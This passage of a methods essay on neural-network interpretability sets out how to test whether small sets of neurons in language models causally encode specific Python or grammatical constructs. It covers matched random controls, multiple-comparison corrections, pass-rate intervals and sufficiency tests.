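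The activity of the control neurons also matters. If most randomly chosen neurons are nearly inactive on loops, ablating them changes little, and any set of active neurons will look important by comparison. Replacing a hidden neuron's value a with a substitute s changes the output of its MLP layer by (s − a)w, where w is the neuron's vector of output weights. A good control therefore matches the size of this change, |s − a| times the length of w, on the same prompts. The comparison then tests whether the choice of neurons matters beyond the size of the change.

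*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports this kind of control for learned features instead of neurons. It compares each feature with five random controls that had similar activation, measured at the same positions. Removing the selected features did more damage than removing their controls, even in the quarter with the weakest activation.

Huang's experiment shows how much good controls can change a conclusion. Huang selected five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half.

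| Measure | Selected heads | Random heads, average | Random heads, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| harm to copying | 0.412 | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| harm to copying minus harm to arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.011 | −0.130 to 0.163 |

None of 1,000 random sets did as much harm to copying as the selected heads, and neither did any of 1,000 sets from the same layers. But 0.139 is within the normal range for random heads, with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The heads matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but there is no reliable evidence that they are specific to it. (In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the selected heads did pass the specificity test.)

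Huang could test so many random control sets because each set's score is the average of its heads' individual effects, so no random set required a new run of the model. This shortcut would be risky for neurons. Liu and colleagues looked at 103 questions that the model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons switched off but incorrectly with 3,000 off. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of them. The other 78 failures occurred only when both groups were off together, and adding up the neurons' separate effects would miss them.

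In a stricter control, the researcher shuffles the construct labels, reruns the complete selection procedure on them, and ablates whatever it selects. This control has the same biases as the real search, such as a bias toward neurons with unusually variable activity. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports 99 such reruns of an adaptive selection procedure. For circuits, the nonsense-task control serves a similar purpose.

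Even if ablating a set of neurons damages one concept more than ablating its controls does, the set still needs to be tested on the other columns of the matrix. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone" neurons whose ablation makes a model collapse, while ablating random neurons from the same layers and modules does only limited damage. If the `for` set included one of these neurons, ablating the set would damage loops far more than ablating its controls, but it would also break everything else.

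### A curve instead of a threshold

Testing every concept with the same number of neurons favours some concepts over others. Liu and colleagues varied the number from 10 to 50,000. Ablating 50 neurons cut the model's accuracy at identifying a star's constellation from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, accuracy was still about 20% with 50,000 neurons ablated. A study that ablated only 50 neurons would have found a compact set for constellations but missed occupations.

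The effect on other concepts is just as important to measure. Average accuracy on other relations stayed roughly stable until Liu and colleagues had ablated 3,000 to 10,000 neurons, and then it also fell. Ablating the 50,000 neurons selected for company headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to zero. A useful report would plot three curves against set size: harm to the construct itself, harm to the most closely related construct, and harm from matched random sets. If coding is compact, the first curve should rise well before the other two.

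When estimates of harm are noisy, treating the construct with the largest estimate among many as the nearest one tends to overstate the harm to it, much as picking the layer with the largest effect overstates that effect. The researcher should therefore identify the nearest construct on one part of the data and measure the contrast on another.

### Many constructs, many chances to pass

If no set has a real effect, testing 24 constructs at a significance threshold of 0.05 still produces 1.2 false passes on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to human emotions because the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The paper shows that an uncorrected analysis of a language model with random weights also finds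 components that seem to track the sentiment of film reviews.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/24, or about 0.002. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank/24, and passes every construct up to that point. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.008, and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni passes only the first construct, while Benjamini-Hochberg passes all four. Benjamini-Hochberg is designed to keep the expected share of false passes among all passes below 5%, which suits a survey of a whole grammar.

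Correcting for multiple tests also raises the number of random control sets needed. If none of B random sets matches the selected one, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching the corrected threshold of 0.05/24 takes at least 479 sets.

These tests would take days on a single graphics processor. Wilam recorded activity for two languages in two models with about 640,000 runs of short prompts, which took roughly 24 hours on one A100. At that rate, a full matrix for 24 constructs with 100 test prompts each would take a little over two hours. Testing 500 random sets per construct, on the construct itself and its nearest relative, would take less than four days. Testing several set sizes would multiply the running time.

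### How many constructs did the researcher try?

A pass rate means little without its denominator. In Wilam's ablations of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, four of the seven constructs with reported figures passed clearly. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying pass rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of constructs tried, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

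| Constructs tried | Observed pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (those with reported figures) | 57% | 25 to 84% |
| 24 (all that Wilam probed in this model) | 17% | 7 to 36% |
| 58 (all testable Python concepts, including builtins) | 7% | 3 to 16% |

Wilam doesn't say how many constructs were tried. It must be more than seven, because Wilam also reports that constructs with fewer than about twenty selected coordinates showed no measurable effect. The documentation of the code repository, *Atlas2x2*, lists the four passes and the failure of `Break`, but no total. The accompanying dataset includes the measured effects, so it should be possible to count the constructs tried. Without that count, the four passes don't show whether compact sets are common or rare.

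Even with the correct denominator, the interval would still be approximate because it treats the constructs as independent draws from a larger population. Some constructs, such as `for` and `while`, are related. If a researcher tests the whole grammar, there is also no larger population of Python constructs to estimate, and the remaining uncertainty is about the individual verdicts and other models.

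### Sufficiency and repetition

The matrix D tests necessity and specificity. To test sufficiency, the researcher could leave the attention heads on, as Arora and colleagues did, because a few hundred neurons are unlikely to generate Python on their own.

Another option is to ablate the sets for all 24 constructs at once, then restore one set at a time. If restoring the `for` set brings back performance on `for` but not on `while` or `import`, the set is sufficient given the rest of the model. The results form a second matrix, which can be analysed in the same way as D. Researchers should then test the sets that pass with causal scrubbing or random ablations outside the set, since a search can find neurons that work only after ablation.

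The experiment also needs repeating with new prompts, other languages and other models, ideally including models that differ only in their random starting weights. The matrices can be compared directly across models, but the neuron lists can't, because neuron 863 in one model has no particular counterpart in another. If ablating the `for` set damages `while` but not `import` in several models, those models share a pattern of organisation, whichever neurons are involved.

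Such agreement isn't guaranteed, even between models trained on the same data. Liu and colleagues found no consistent pattern across their two models in how ablating one relation's neurons harmed accuracy on others. Ablating the neurons for a landmark's country made the smaller model better at naming the landmark's continent and the larger model worse. With 50 test questions per relation, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so some of these differences may be noise.

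### What existing software can do

*CircuitKIT*, the toolkit that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, automates a good part of this work. It offers 13 methods for finding circuits, though Seth and colleagues have tested only six across several model families. A researcher can supply prompts as a spreadsheet with columns for the original and altered versions. By default, the software drops pairs with different token counts, which could remove many checker prompts unless the researcher writes both versions to have the same number of tokens.

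The software's six checks include keeping only the circuit, comparing it with random circuits of the same size, and repeating the search on new samples. The software can also test each task's circuit on every other task and print the results as a matrix. That matrix shows how well a circuit performs on other tasks when the software keeps only that circuit. Neither the matrix nor the six checks measure how much ablating one concept's circuit harms another concept, so the researcher would have to add the matrix D, along with controls matched for layer and activity.

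By default, *CircuitKIT* searches for neurons among the coordinates that an MLP layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. Searching hidden units requires a different option. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer hidden units than output coordinates for English agreement, so the default could make a compact circuit look large.

### Results that would decide the question

The case for compact coding would be strong if, for most constructs on the original list, ablating a few hundred hidden neurons clearly harmed performance on new prompts, did more harm, after correction, than ablating matched controls, and produced a large nearest-concept contrast. The same constructs should pass these tests in several models. Success with `import` alone would show only that compact sets exist.

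The case against small, concept-specific sets of neurons would be strong if harm to a construct appeared only at set sizes that harmed related and unrelated constructs equally, and if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a smaller effect. For example, if the harm varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 prompts give each entry of D a standard error of 0.03, which is too large to detect a contrast of 0.02. Even a precise negative result would apply only to neurons, not to directions in the residual stream.

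A mixed result seems quite likely, judging by the 67 phenomena in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. The overlap between the sets of units for two phenomena ranged from 0.05% to 86.05%, and no unit belonged to all 67 sets in any model. Different tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") shared 68.9% of their units on average. Tests of quantifiers shared very few, even though each had a reproducible set.

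The units for determiner-noun, subject-verb and pronoun-antecedent agreement also overlapped by 15 to 23%, compared with 6 to 8% between agreement and other grammar. But agreement units also overlapped by 13.3% with units that responded when the researchers swapped a noun or verb for another of similar length and frequency, so some of the sharing may have little to do with grammar. The study didn't ablate the units for one phenomenon and test another, which would settle the matter.

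In code, a mixed result would appear as blocks in the matrix. Ablating either the `for`-loop set or the `while`-loop set might harm both kinds of loop and nothing else. `import` might have its own set, and assignments might have no separable set. An engineer could then disable both kinds of loop together, but not `for` loops alone.
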